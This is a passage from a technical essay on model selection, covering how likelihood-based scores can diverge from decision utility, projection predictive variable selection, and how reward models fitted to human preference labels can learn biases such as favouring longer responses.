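A defender of the log score could make the weaker claim that a better fit helps on average across the many goals people might have, even if it doesn't help with every one. The locked-room story in *More accurate models can be worse* is a counterexample, because the tourist lost the door's password by trading the register for the more detailed library.

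Suppose there are 10,000 possible passwords. Knowing the right one improves the log score by ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, while the library could easily improve it by thousands of nats more than the register does. If 990 of 1,000 possible goals require getting out of the room, the register helps with those 990 and the library with at most 10. The log score counts the password once, however many goals depend on it. A better fit is sure to help on average only if the goals depend on facts roughly in proportion to how much those facts improve the score.

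Such facts also exist outside stories. A yes-or-no entry about a penicillin allergy is a tiny part of a patient's record, but it matters for many treatments. A commenter on the essay says programmers see something similar in databases, where software uses statistics about the data to find the fastest way to answer a query. More detailed statistics usually help, but occasionally they make the software choose a slower method.

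The story is also an argument against choosing models by their utility for a single goal. The register was useless while the tourist only wanted dinner, and anyone who scored it by how well it helped find restaurants would have discarded it, and the password with it. Another commenter proposed that an agent should learn most from observations that coincide with unexpected success or failure. The essay's author replied that this favours information the agent can already connect to its goal and misses information that becomes useful later.

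Not knowing the goal is therefore a good reason to keep detail when doing so sacrifices little, but a weaker reason to prefer the model with the higher likelihood when that means giving up something else. The author doesn't claim that such bad trades are common, and allows that a better fit may be good enough in practice.

A modeller who doesn't know the utility function can also try several. Jessica Hullman, in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, recommends examining results over a class of utility functions or comparing a few plausible ones. If the same model wins under all of them, the modeller can choose it without knowing which utility function is right.

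### Changing the score

Schervish's theorem also lets modellers design a score by choosing its weights. Putting all the weight on one cutoff gives the expected utility of that decision, and spreading it over a range suits a modeller who knows roughly what the cutoff will be. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for clinical risk models, with more weight on the cutoffs that matter in practice. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses weights proportional to

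c^(a−1) × (1 − c)^(b−1)

to score AI agents that report how likely they are to complete a task. Setting a and b to 1 gives the Brier score, and making a smaller than b moves the weight towards low cutoffs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) instead fixes the relative cost of the two errors and averages over different rates of disease, which suits a model that several hospitals will use.

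Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, also change the score, but they do so because a few extreme observations can dominate the log score. In their example, 80 per cent of observations come from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the rest from one with a standard deviation of 10. One candidate model is the narrow curve alone. The other is centred on 3, which is clearly wrong, but allows for extreme values. The narrow model predicts observations from the narrow curve better by about 2 nats each, but predicts those from the wide curve worse by about 45. Its expected log score is therefore lower, at −11.3 compared with −3.9 for the other model.

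Choi and colleagues replace the log score with a family of scores,

p(x)^(β−1) / (β − 1) − (1/β) × ∫ p(t)^β dt,

where p(x) is the density the model gave to the observed value, and the integral runs over all possible values. Each score in the family has its own measure of distance from the truth, called a Bregman divergence. As β approaches 1, the score becomes the log score, apart from a constant. When β is above 1, a single observation can have only a limited effect on the comparison. With β = 2, the narrow model scores 0.09 and its rival −0.06, so the ranking reverses. This would be an improvement for someone who needs to predict typical values, but not for an insurer who could go bankrupt because of the extreme ones.

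Choi and colleagues use the same score to fit the models and to compare them. They prove that, with enough data, their method selects the model closest to the truth by the divergence they chose. If an analyst fits the models by one score and compares them by another, the selected model may not be the closest by either, because each model's parameters were fitted to a different score from the one used in the comparison.

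Changing the score in this way doesn't remove irrelevant detail. If we apply the score with β = 2 to whole records at the clinic, using sums instead of integrals, model A scores 0.103 and model B 0.235. Model B still wins because we are still scoring the codes.

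## Projecting a rich model onto a smaller one

An analyst who doesn't know which decisions a model will inform has good reason to keep detail in it. But a detailed model may need measurements that are expensive to collect, or be too slow for everyday use. One solution is to build the best predictive model available, called the reference model, and then fit a smaller model to its predictions instead of to the data. Statisticians call this second step projection.

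The idea goes back to Lindley (1968), who wanted to choose variables for linear regression. As Piironen and Vehtari recount, his reference model used all the variables, and he used squared error to compare its predictions with those of smaller models. San Martini and Spezzaferri (1984) used KL divergence instead, and their reference was an average over all the candidate models. Goutis and Robert (1998) and Dupuis and Robert (2003) then worked out a practical way to project one model onto another. In *Advances in projection predictive inference*, McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of current practice. They note that machine-learning researchers do something closely related when they train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher".

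### How projection works

A computer usually represents the posterior distribution of a Bayesian reference model's parameters by several thousand random draws. For each draw θ*, the method of Goutis and Robert finds the parameter values of the smaller model, or submodel, that minimise

(1/n) × Σ KL(p(y | xᵢ, θ*), p(y | xᵢ, θ)).

Here xᵢ is what the analyst knows about case i, and the sum runs over all n cases. The reference model takes the place of the truth in the KL divergence. The projected draws together serve as the submodel's posterior, so the analyst needs a prior only for the reference model. Matching the two averaged predictions directly would be more exact, but that requires optimising over all the draws at once, which takes too much computation.

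For linear and logistic regression, projection is the same as maximum likelihood with the reference model's predictions in place of the observed outcomes. *Bayesian projection approaches to variable selection and exploring model uncertainty* (Nott and Leng, 2009) describes this as fitting "to the fit". Suppose the reference model gave a 30 per cent risk of infection to a patient who turned out to be infected. Projection would use 0.3 as her outcome instead of the 1 used in ordinary fitting.

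In linear regression, we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose a reference model predicts body fat from waist and weight, which we scale so that each has a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.8. One posterior draw adds 2 units of fat per unit of waist and 1 per unit of weight, with a noise variance of 1. Projecting this draw onto the possible submodels gives:

| Variables kept | Coefficients | Noise variance | KL divergence |
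|---|---|---|---|
| Waist and weight | 2 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waist | 2.8 | 1.36 | 0.154 |
| Weight | 2.6 | 2.44 | 0.446 |
| Neither | none | 9.2 | 1.110 |

Leaving weight out of the submodel raises the coefficient for waist from 2 to 2.8, because people with larger waists also tend to weigh more. Waist can't fully replace weight, so the two models' predictions still differ, with an average squared difference of 0.36. The projection adds this to the noise variance, so the submodel's predictive uncertainty reflects the lost precision. The KL divergence is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two noise variances.

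Dupuis and Robert used these divergences to decide how many variables to keep. They calculated a submodel's relative explanatory power by dividing its divergence by that of the model with no variables and subtracting the result from 1. For waist alone, this is 1 − 0.154/1.110, or 86 per cent. They suggested keeping the simplest submodel that reaches a threshold such as 90 per cent, which here means keeping both variables.

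Piironen and Vehtari consider this divergence an unreliable measure of how well a submodel will predict. The reference model is never exactly right, so a submodel can differ from it and still be as close to the truth. Most analysts therefore now use the divergence to decide the order in which variables enter, and a held-out log score to decide how many to keep.

### Searching for a submodel

McLatchie and colleagues start with a reference model that the analyst would be happy to use as it stands. The analyst should check whether its conclusions depend too much on the prior, whether data simulated from it look like the real data, and how well it predicts held-out cases.

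Next, a forward search starts with no variables, tries adding each one, and keeps the one that brings the submodel closest to the reference model in KL divergence. It repeats this with the remaining variables. Running the search through all 13 variables takes 92 projections, compared with 8,192 to try every combination. To save time, McLatchie and colleagues usually group the posterior draws into about 20 clusters for the search, and use about 400 draws to score the resulting submodels.

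The search produces one submodel of each size, and the analyst estimates the log score of each by cross-validation. McLatchie and colleagues give two rules for choosing among them. One is to take the smallest submodel whose total log score is within one standard error of the reference model's, using the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The other is to take the smallest submodel whose total is at most 4 nats below the reference model's. They report that the second rule gave more stable choices and better predictions in experiments they don't present, though it sometimes kept more variables.

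Both rules tend to keep more variables as the sample grows. A loss of 4 nats is 0.016 nats per person in a sample of 251, but only 0.0004 in a sample of 10,000. Under the other rule, the loss from dropping a useful predictor grows in proportion to the sample size, while the standard error grows only with its square root. With a large enough sample, both rules, like BIC, will keep any variable that improves the predictions, however slightly.

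### Body fat from two measurements

McLatchie and colleagues illustrate the method with data on 251 people. Measuring body fat accurately is expensive, so the goal is to predict it from as few as possible of 13 simpler measurements, including age, height, weight and the circumference of various body parts.

They first searched for submodels using all 251 people, and then cross-validated each submodel's score. Submodels with more than about five measurements scored higher than the reference model with all 13, some by at least one standard error. These scores were too optimistic because the search had already used data from the people who were later held out to score the submodels.

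The remedy is to repeat the search in every round of cross-validation, without the held-out people. McLatchie and colleagues recommend this whenever a submodel scores much higher than the reference model. They show the effect on a second data set, with 395 Portuguese school students and 30 predictors. The scores from the original search peaked at about 12 predictors, where they exceeded the reference model's. Repeating the search in every round reduced this bias, but the scores fluctuated from one submodel size to the next because different rounds added the predictors in different orders. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the scores before choosing a size.

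Pavone, Piironen and colleagues (2020), in *Using reference models in variable selection*, compared projection with stepwise regression on the body-fat data, first with the original variables and then with enough meaningless ones added to bring the total to about 100. Their stepwise regression started with all the variables and removed them one at a time for as long as this improved AIC.

| | Variables kept | Meaningless variables kept | Typical error |
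|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, original data | 2 | | 4.5 |
| Stepwise, original data | 7 | | 4.5 |
| Projection, extra variables | 2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Stepwise, extra variables | 23 | 15 | 5.1 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error on held-out people. On the original data, two measurements predicted body fat as well as seven did, and almost as well as all 13, which gave a typical error of 4.4.

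Projection was also more consistent. Pavone and colleagues resampled the people 100 times and ran both methods on each resample. Projection always kept the abdomen measurement, and it selected exactly abdomen and weight in 39 per cent of the resamples. The most common set of variables selected by stepwise regression appeared in only 4 per cent.

One of these methods is Bayesian and the other isn't, so they differ in several ways. To isolate the effect of the reference model, Pavone and colleagues ran stepwise regression on the reference model's predictions instead of on measured body fat, with the meaningless variables included. The average error fell from 6.9 to 4.7, and the average number of meaningless variables fell from 48 to 25. They attribute this to the reference model filtering noise. A person's measured body fat includes random variation that a meaningless variable may happen to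 match, and the reference model's prediction contains much less of it.

### Piironen and Vehtari's comparison

Piironen and Vehtari used simulated data to compare ten methods of choosing variables. Each data set had 100 variables in groups of five, and only the first 15 variables affected the outcome. Variables in the same group had a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and noise made up 30 per cent of the variation in the outcome. They ran each method on samples of 100, 200 and 400 cases, with 50 data sets for each combination of sample size and correlation. They then measured the log score of the chosen model on 1,000 new cases. The reference model averaged over many combinations of variables, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

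None of the methods found a submodel that predicted better on average than the reference model. Six of them searched for the variables with the best estimated predictive performance, such as the best cross-validated log score. With 100 cases, these six chose models that predicted about as badly as a model with no variables, or worse. They did reasonably well only with 400 cases. Projection predicted almost as well as the reference model even with 100 cases, using about 10 to 15 variables.

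This was true even though ranking variables by their posterior probability of belonging in the model was slightly more reliable than projection at finding the 15 that mattered. With every ranking Piironen and Vehtari used, fitting the submodels' parameters by projection gave better predictions than fitting them to the data. They suggest that projection passes on the reference model's prior information and noise estimate.

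Their results were similar on five real data sets, which ranged from crime figures for 1,992 places, with 102 variables, to samples from 54 people in an ovarian cancer study, with 1,536 variables. Projection gave the most consistent results, although the five most probable variables predicted better on the ovarian data.

Choosing how many variables to keep was harder. Piironen and Vehtari had required 95 per cent relative explanatory power, which kept too few variables on two data sets and too many on two others. They recommend using held-out scores to decide how much accuracy to give up and how certain to be of not losing more. In their Sonar example, which has 60 variables and 208 cases, an analyst who wanted to be 97.5 per cent sure of losing no more than 0.01 nats per case would keep about 35 variables. An analyst who accepted a 2.5 per cent chance of staying within that limit would keep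 only three.

Vehtari is an author of all three papers and helped develop the method, so independent comparisons would be valuable. McLatchie and colleagues see little need for projection when there are fewer than about ten candidate models, and no clear advantage when the aim is to find every variable related to the outcome. Piironen and Vehtari would use the reference model if collecting variables cost nothing.

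### Small losses that matter

Projection drops variables that add little to the reference model's predictions. Whether those predictions matter to anyone doesn't enter the calculation. In the clerk example, the clinical sign predicts the need for treatment, and the clerk's identity predicts the administrative code. A reference model that uses both gives the correct probabilities for the whole record. If a submodel has room for only one predictor, the losses from projection, in nats per patient, are:

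| Predictor kept | Need for treatment | Code | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical sign | 0 | 1.219 | 1.219 |
| Clerk | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |

An analyst who projects the whole record keeps the clerk as a predictor and drops the clinical sign, the only predictor useful to the doctor. If the analyst projects only the prediction of whether treatment is needed, the loss is 0 with the sign and 0.368 with the clerk, so the analyst keeps the sign.

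Without a limit on the number of predictors, an analyst following the stopping rules would keep both. Dropping the sign loses about 37 nats over 100 patients, far more than the 4-nat threshold. But an analyst following the rules can still drop a predictor that would improve decisions. Suppose half of all patients need treatment, and a blood test divides them into two equal groups whose probabilities of needing it are 0.55 and 0.45. A submodel without the test gives everyone 0.5, which loses only 0.005 nats per patient. Over 500 patients that is 2.5 nats, so the analyst would drop the test. Yet at a cutoff of 0.5, using the test would prevent 25 wrong decisions among the 500. By contrast, dropping the clerk loses more than 4 nats after only four patients.

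Most analysts who use projection are partly protected from the first mistake. McLatchie and colleagues discuss only models with a single outcome and leave multiple outcomes to future work, so an analyst has to pick one outcome before starting. Someone who picks the need for treatment would never project the codes. But the analyst still has to pick the right outcome, and even then KL divergence may not measure what matters, as in the blood test example.

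### Separating the model from the summary

The KL divergence leaves out the cost of collecting each variable. Lindley's earlier version of the method included it, according to Nott and Leng, so the analyst can compare that cost with the loss of accuracy. In the example with waist and weight, dropping weight increases the expected squared error by 0.36. If an error of that size matters less than the trouble of weighing people, the analyst should measure only their waists. If measuring waists is much more trouble than weighing, it may be better to keep weight instead, although this increases the expected squared error by 1.44.

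Hahn and Carvalho (2015) made the separation between fitting a model and summarising it more explicit. Li, Tokdar and Xu (2025), in *A Bayesian decision-theoretic approach to sparse estimation*, explain and extend their method. The analyst first fits a Bayesian linear regression using all the variables, with whatever prior seems reasonable. The second step is to look for coefficients b that minimise

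Σ (fᵢ − gᵢ)² + λ × Σ |bⱼ|,

where fᵢ is the full model's average prediction for case i, gᵢ is the prediction using b, and λ sets the penalty for large coefficients. As λ increases, more of the coefficients become exactly zero, and their variables drop out. The analyst chooses λ by checking how much predictive accuracy the summary loses compared with the full model.

The analyst's beliefs about the world go into the prior, and the purpose of the summary goes into the loss function in the second step. Li and colleagues point out that one fitted model can therefore be summarized differently for different purposes. For example, an analyst could report the full model's average coefficients to give the best predictions, and a short list of variables to explain which ones matter most.

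The loss function also affects the quality of the summary. Hahn and Carvalho's penalty shrinks every coefficient, including the large ones, so the method may compensate by keeping irrelevant variables with small coefficients. Li and colleagues instead multiply the penalty on each variable by the posterior probability that its true coefficient is zero, so a variable that almost certainly matters has almost no penalty. In their tests, this gave better summaries than Hahn and Carvalho's original version.

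The same approach works for models other than regression. Bolfarine, Lopes and Carvalho (2025), in *Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models*, fitted a flexible model to the velocities of 82 galaxies. They then summarised it as a mixture of three or four bell curves, and used two loss functions to divide the galaxies into groups without refitting the flexible model.

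### Predicting only what the decision needs

*Fast, Optimal, and Targeted Predictions using Parametrized Decision Analysis* (Kowal, 2020) describes a method in which the analyst fits one detailed model to all the data and then chooses a target to predict, defined as a function h of the data. If the data record a person's physical activity throughout the day, h could be the average level, the highest level or the time of peak activity.

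For each person, the analyst simulates many possible days from the detailed model, calculates h for each day, and averages the results. Averaging the days before calculating h can give a different result. Suppose a person is equally likely to reach an activity level of 100 at 9 a.m. or at 5 p.m., and does nothing for the rest of the day. The expected peak is 100, but the average of the two days peaks at only 50.

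The analyst then fits a simple rule g, such as a linear formula with few variables, to these averages. Kowal proves that under squared error this is the same as minimising the expected error of the rule over all the simulated days. If h̄ is the average of h for a person, then

expected (h − g)² = variance of h + (h̄ − g)².

The variance doesn't depend on the rule, so only the second term affects the choice. As in Hahn and Carvalho's method, a penalty removes variables that add little.

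Kowal also compares rules of different sizes. He calls a rule acceptable if, under the detailed model, it has a reasonable chance of predicting new cases nearly as well as the best rule. In the main analysis, he required at least a 10 per cent chance that the rule's error would exceed the best rule's by no more than a set margin, which was zero for some targets and 1 per cent for others. He highlights the acceptable rule with the fewest variables.

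He applied the method to 1,012 Americans aged 50 to 85 who had worn activity monitors on their hips for several days in 2005 and 2006. The possible predictors included age, education, smoking, drinking, illnesses and laboratory measurements. For three of the targets, the selected predictors were:

| Target | Predictors |
|---|---|
| Average activity | Age, body mass index, gender, ethnicity, HDL cholesterol, coronary heart disease, smoking, diabetes |
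| Peak activity | The same eight |
| Time of peak | Ethnicity alone is acceptable |

The best-scoring rule for the time of peak activity used 11 predictors, but its error was less than 1 per cent lower than that of any other rule, including the one that used only ethnicity. None of the predictors had a strong linear relationship with when people were most active. Someone scheduling exercise classes would therefore gain little from asking about smoking or diabetes, although both help to predict how active people are.

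When Kowal changed the target from average to peak activity, the selected variables stayed the same, because the same people tend to score high on both. The selection changed substantially when the target was the time of peak activity. Specifying the target therefore helps an analyst more when the possible targets are less closely related.

Kowal also fitted the models on part of the data and tested them on the rest, using 20 different splits. The small rules predicted almost as well as the best rules, and better than rules fitted directly to the observed activity. Surprisingly, they also predicted much better for new people than the detailed model did, whose predictions were highly inaccurate. A reference model can therefore be useful for fitting a small rule even when it predicts new cases poorly. In simulations where the target was the peak time, Kowal's rules were more accurate than ordinary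 projection from a model fitted only to the observed peak times.

### Using the reference model to compare decisions

After choosing a target, an analyst must still choose how to measure errors in predicting it. For yes-or-no targets, Kowal replaces squared error with a version of the log score, which again gives weight to precision that may not affect the decision. For example, an analyst who used KL divergence to choose between models C and D would keep D, even though a doctor with a cutoff of 0.5 makes fewer mistakes using C.

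Projection can also move a forecast to the wrong side of the cutoff. Suppose a reference model gives the correct risks for patients with and without a fever. If we project it onto the earlier model in which a fever doubles the risk, we get the same forecasts as when we fitted that model by maximum likelihood. A doctor using the projected model would therefore treat nobody, although she would have treated the right patients if she had used the reference model.

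An analyst who knows the utility can avoid this by comparing the decisions that result from different versions of the small model, using the reference model's probabilities, as in the M-completed setting. Here she would choose a version that leads the doctor to treat patients with a fever and no others. McLatchie and colleagues say that information about a future decision fits naturally into projection, but they leave the details to later work.

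Projection can also reduce the noise that makes it hard to choose models by utility. The comparison of models E and F depended on only about 20 patients. A reference model can use all the data to estimate those patients' risks, so their outcomes affect the comparison less. But any error in the reference model then affects the choice.

Some of those errors come from the records. A reference model fitted to the results of the laboratory test that misses half of all infections will underestimate the infection rate. Even if the analyst then chooses the right target and utility, and a small model that matches the reference perfectly, the doctor will still leave infected patients untreated.

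## What preference labels record and what a reward model is used for

A developer wants to know which of two responses is better, but a preference label records which one an annotator chose. The label can therefore differ from the target, as the laboratory test's results did.

### Fitting rewards to labels

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Most developers connect rewards to labels through the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give it as

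P(annotator prefers response 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The difference between the rewards is therefore the log-odds that the annotator prefers response 1.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise

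Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

which is the log likelihood of the labels. Machine-learning researchers, including Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, usually flip the sign and minimise the result, which they call the loss. A model that gives every response the same reward has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats per label.

After training, the developer uses the model's rewards rather than its predicted labels, either to select the highest-reward response from several generated for a new prompt or to train a policy to produce responses that get high rewards. Both uses assume that a higher reward means a better response. That assumption would be safe if annotators' choices depended only on quality, because the response they were more likely to choose would always be the better one.

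### A label that depends on quality and length

Suppose two responses to a prompt always differ in both quality and length. Let q be +1 if the first response is better and −1 if the second is, and let l be +1 if the first is longer and −1 if the second is. Quality and length are independent, so the longer response is better half the time. Annotators care about both but give length twice the weight, and the log-odds that they prefer the first response are q + 2l.

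| The first response is | Log-odds | Chance that an annotator prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Better and longer | 3 | 95% |
| Worse and longer | 1 | 73% |
| Better and shorter | −1 | 27% |
| Worse and shorter | −3 | 5% |

A developer fits three reward models to a very large number of these labels. One can use only quality, another can use only length, and the third can use both.

| Reward model | Loss | Labels predicted correctly | Better response picked |
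|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.668 | 61% | 100% |
| Length only | 0.437 | 84% | 50% |
| Quality and length | 0.387 | 84% | 50% |

Annotators prefer the better response 95 per cent of the time when it is also longer and 27 per cent of the time when it is shorter. A model that uses only quality can do no better than predict the average, 61 per cent. Annotators prefer the longer response 95 per cent of the time when it is better and 73 per cent of the time when it is worse, so a model that uses only length predicts 84 per cent. The length-only model's log-likelihood is higher by 0.232 nats per label, which gives a Bayes factor of about 10 to the power 100 in its favour after 1,000 labels, but it is no better than chance at picking the better response.

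The third model gives exactly the right probability for every label, so its KL divergence from the labels is zero. As with the laboratory test, this accuracy doesn't guarantee that it picks the better response. Whenever quality and length conflict, it gives the longer response the higher reward, so it too picks the better response only half the time.

In the clerk example, a model that used both the clinical sign and the clerk's identity won on likelihood and led to the right treatment. Here the model that uses everything also wins on likelihood, but it fails because the labels are biased towards length.

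This result depends on the numbers chosen. If the log-odds were 2q + l, the correct model of the labels would always pick the better response, because length could never outweigh quality. If the log-odds stayed at q + 2l but the longer response were better 80 per cent of the time, the correct model would pick the better response 80 per cent of the time. To judge how useful a reward model's fit is, a developer therefore needs to know what the annotators responded to and how closely that correlates with quality.

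### Which details affect the ranking

Some details that influence annotators never reach the ranking. Suppose that each reward is the sum of a part a, which depends only on the prompt, and a part b, which depends on the response. The difference between two rewards is then

(a + b₁) − (a + b₂) = b₁ − b₂.

Anything the two responses share, such as the difficulty of the question or the annotator's mood when reading it, cancels out of the preference label. These shared factors also have no effect on the label the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so a reward model can't gain likelihood by learning them.

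Ratings on a scale are different, because a model can predict them better by learning which people give high ratings to everything. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public data set in which people rated several responses to the same prompt from 1 to 100. When the model allowed each person their own taste for features such as length, its predicted ratings became slightly more accurate. But the extra accuracy would not have helped anyone choose between responses, because the share of pairs of responses that the model put in the right order changed by only −0.02 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

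Modeling details of the annotation process can raise the likelihood of pairwise labels without affecting how responses are ranked. If annotators tend to choose whichever response they see first, the log-odds of choosing the first response become r₁ − r₂ + b, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses and b is the advantage of coming first. A model that includes b predicts the labels better, but b drops out when a developer later scores new responses one at a time, because the responses no longer have an order.

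Careless annotators have a similar effect. If half of all annotators choose at random, the chance that an annotator picks response 1 is 0.25 + 0.5 × σ(r₁ − r₂), which is still above a half exactly when r₁ is larger than r₂. Knowing who is careless would improve the predictions but wouldn't change the order of the responses.

Features of the response itself, such as its length or number of headings, do affect the ranking. They can differ between the two responses being compared, so they don't cancel, and they also affect the score the model gives a new response. The length term in the example represents one such feature.

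Some AI judges write their verdict as text instead of returning a number. If a developer trains such a judge by likelihood on written verdicts, the log score counts the wording as well as the verdict. Predicting the verdict can gain at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, over a coin toss. Suppose that four teams of annotators each phrased verdicts in their own way, and the judge can tell from the prompt which team wrote each one. Predicting the phrasing correctly would then gain another ln 4, or 1.386 nats, over guessing evenly among the four, twice as much as the verdict. A large judge might learn both, but a developer who compared saved copies of the judge by total likelihood could choose one that predicts the phrasing better and the verdicts worse. The size of this effect in real judges is uncertain. Developers can avoid it by scoring only the word that names the winner.

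### When the writer's identity predicts the answer

Before reward models became common, researchers found that annotators' habits could inflate a model's score. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three data sets that test language understanding. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. In MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

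They trained the language model BERT on each data set twice, once as usual and once with a code added to every example to identify the annotator who wrote it.

| Data set | Annotators | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.02 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.12 |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | below 0.001 |

The code contains no information about science or logic, so any real gain must come from patterns in what each person wrote. The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, BERT could also recognise the most productive annotators from the text alone, so a model might exploit their habits without the code.

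Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples by people whose work it had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random sample of the same size. To check whether these people had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out all the work of one productive annotator at a time, then moved 10 to 30 per cent of it into the training set. Accuracy on the rest rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. On MNLI it barely changed, perhaps because that data set is much larger and depends less on a few people.

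Held-out data from the same annotators would not have revealed the problem, because the annotators' habits recur there, as the clerks' habits did. This is indirect evidence about reward models, because these annotators wrote the examples, while people who give preference labels choose between texts they did not write.

In PRISM, information about the person added very little. A general model put 65.8 per cent of held-out pairs in the right order. When Chen and colleagues added people's stated priorities, demographics, written feedback and earlier ratings, accuracy rose by at most 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the general model with a more flexible one raised it by 1.11 points without using any personal information. People seemed to differ consistently in how much they liked length, but most had only about six conversations in the data, too few to estimate their tastes well. At least in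 this data set, most of what a model can learn from the ratings is what people have in common.

### What people's choices reward

Much of people's shared preference is for longer responses. PRISM contains 29,347 opening responses from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people in late 2023. Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each response and compared responses to the same prompt, controlling for the model that wrote each one and its position on the screen. The table shows the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features.

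| Feature | Change in rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence | +1.6 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.1 |

Before the conversations, participants said how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness. The survey left out length, which had the strongest association with their ratings. On average, people who said they cared more about a quality gave little or no extra weight to the text feature that Chen and colleagues chose to represent it.

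This doesn't prove that people reward length for its own sake, because a longer response may contain more useful information, and Chen and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a response was correct. Participants tended to describe longer responses as more factual and informative. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length less weight in later ratings, so some of the effect reflects what people want. That part of the effect belongs in the target if a developer wants to satisfy users, but if the developer wants correct answers, length is a nuisance variable, meaning that it affects the labels without being part of the target.

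To isolate the effects of length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to add one of these features while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between the amount of a feature and which response was chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People therefore mildly disliked these features when little else changed.

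The annotators who labelled the training data for these reward models tended to choose responses with some of the same features. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, they chose the response with list formatting 65.5 per cent of the time when only one had it, and the response with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one had it. A model with no other information about the responses could gain 0.049 nats per comparison from the list pattern and 0.004 from the jargon pattern, or 49 and 4 nats over 1,000 such comparisons, so maximum likelihood would favour learning both.

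In the rewritten pairs that tested list formatting, the reward models' choices differed from the majority's in only about 15 per cent of cases, because people liked lists too. The models also favoured jargon, but on jargon and vagueness their choices differed from the majority's in more than half of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify slight patterns in the labels. In ordinary data, jargon often comes with other properties, which makes it hard for a model to learn which of them the annotator liked.

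A reward model can therefore go wrong even when annotators' tastes match the target, if it attributes their choices to the wrong feature. In the quality-and-length example, by contrast, the fitted model was exactly right about the labels. More varied comparisons would help with misattribution, because they would provide evidence that annotators don't choose jargon for its own sake, but they would not help when annotators really do put length before quality.

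What a reward model learns also depends on which preference labels it is trained on. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) searches automatically for features that people can understand and uses 50 of them to predict preferences in each of two data sets. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons between assistant responses, the features with the largest positive weights were educational content and clear, distinct sections. In SHP, the other data set, conveying surprise had the largest weight, and being longer and more detailed also ranked near the top.

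Oprea and Bâra also used HH-RLHF, and tested ten language models as reward models. They measured how well the rewards separated chosen responses from rejected ones using ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the text alone, every model scored below 0.74. When they added each response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was in meaning to the prompt, all ten models improved, and the best reached 0.84.

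A developer who chose the model by fit would adopt the extra measurements. The developer probably wants to avoid toxic responses, but may not want to favour a particular length. Better label prediction could come from either, so it doesn't by itself show that the new model ranks responses better.

### Labels without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no preference. So far we have assumed that they do, even if they prefer the wrong things. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can alter the answers.

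In the PRISM data set, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings that the same person had given to nearly the same exchange. In 136 of those pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In a second data set, PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

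If this inconsistency were random, it would lower the best achievable likelihood, but enough labels would still recover the order of the responses, as they did when half the annotators tossed a coin. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it was not random in PluriHarms, where the more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent ones. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

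That figure applies to prompts rated one at a time against a fixed threshold. When an annotator compares two responses, equal leniency towards both cancels out, so a lenient annotator would make the same choice as a stricter one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labels are probably valid when one response is clearly better, and they leave open whether filtering annotators would improve reward models. Their evidence is most worrying for judgements about harm and values, where people may not have settled views for a label to record.

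### Better predictions of behaviour, worse estimates of values

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans make a more general argument about inferring people's values from their actions. They discuss inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's actions and looks for the reward function, or goals, that would explain them. Nobody observes the goals directly, so the system can only check its theory against the actions. Preference labels are also actions, and a reward model is a theory of the goals behind them.

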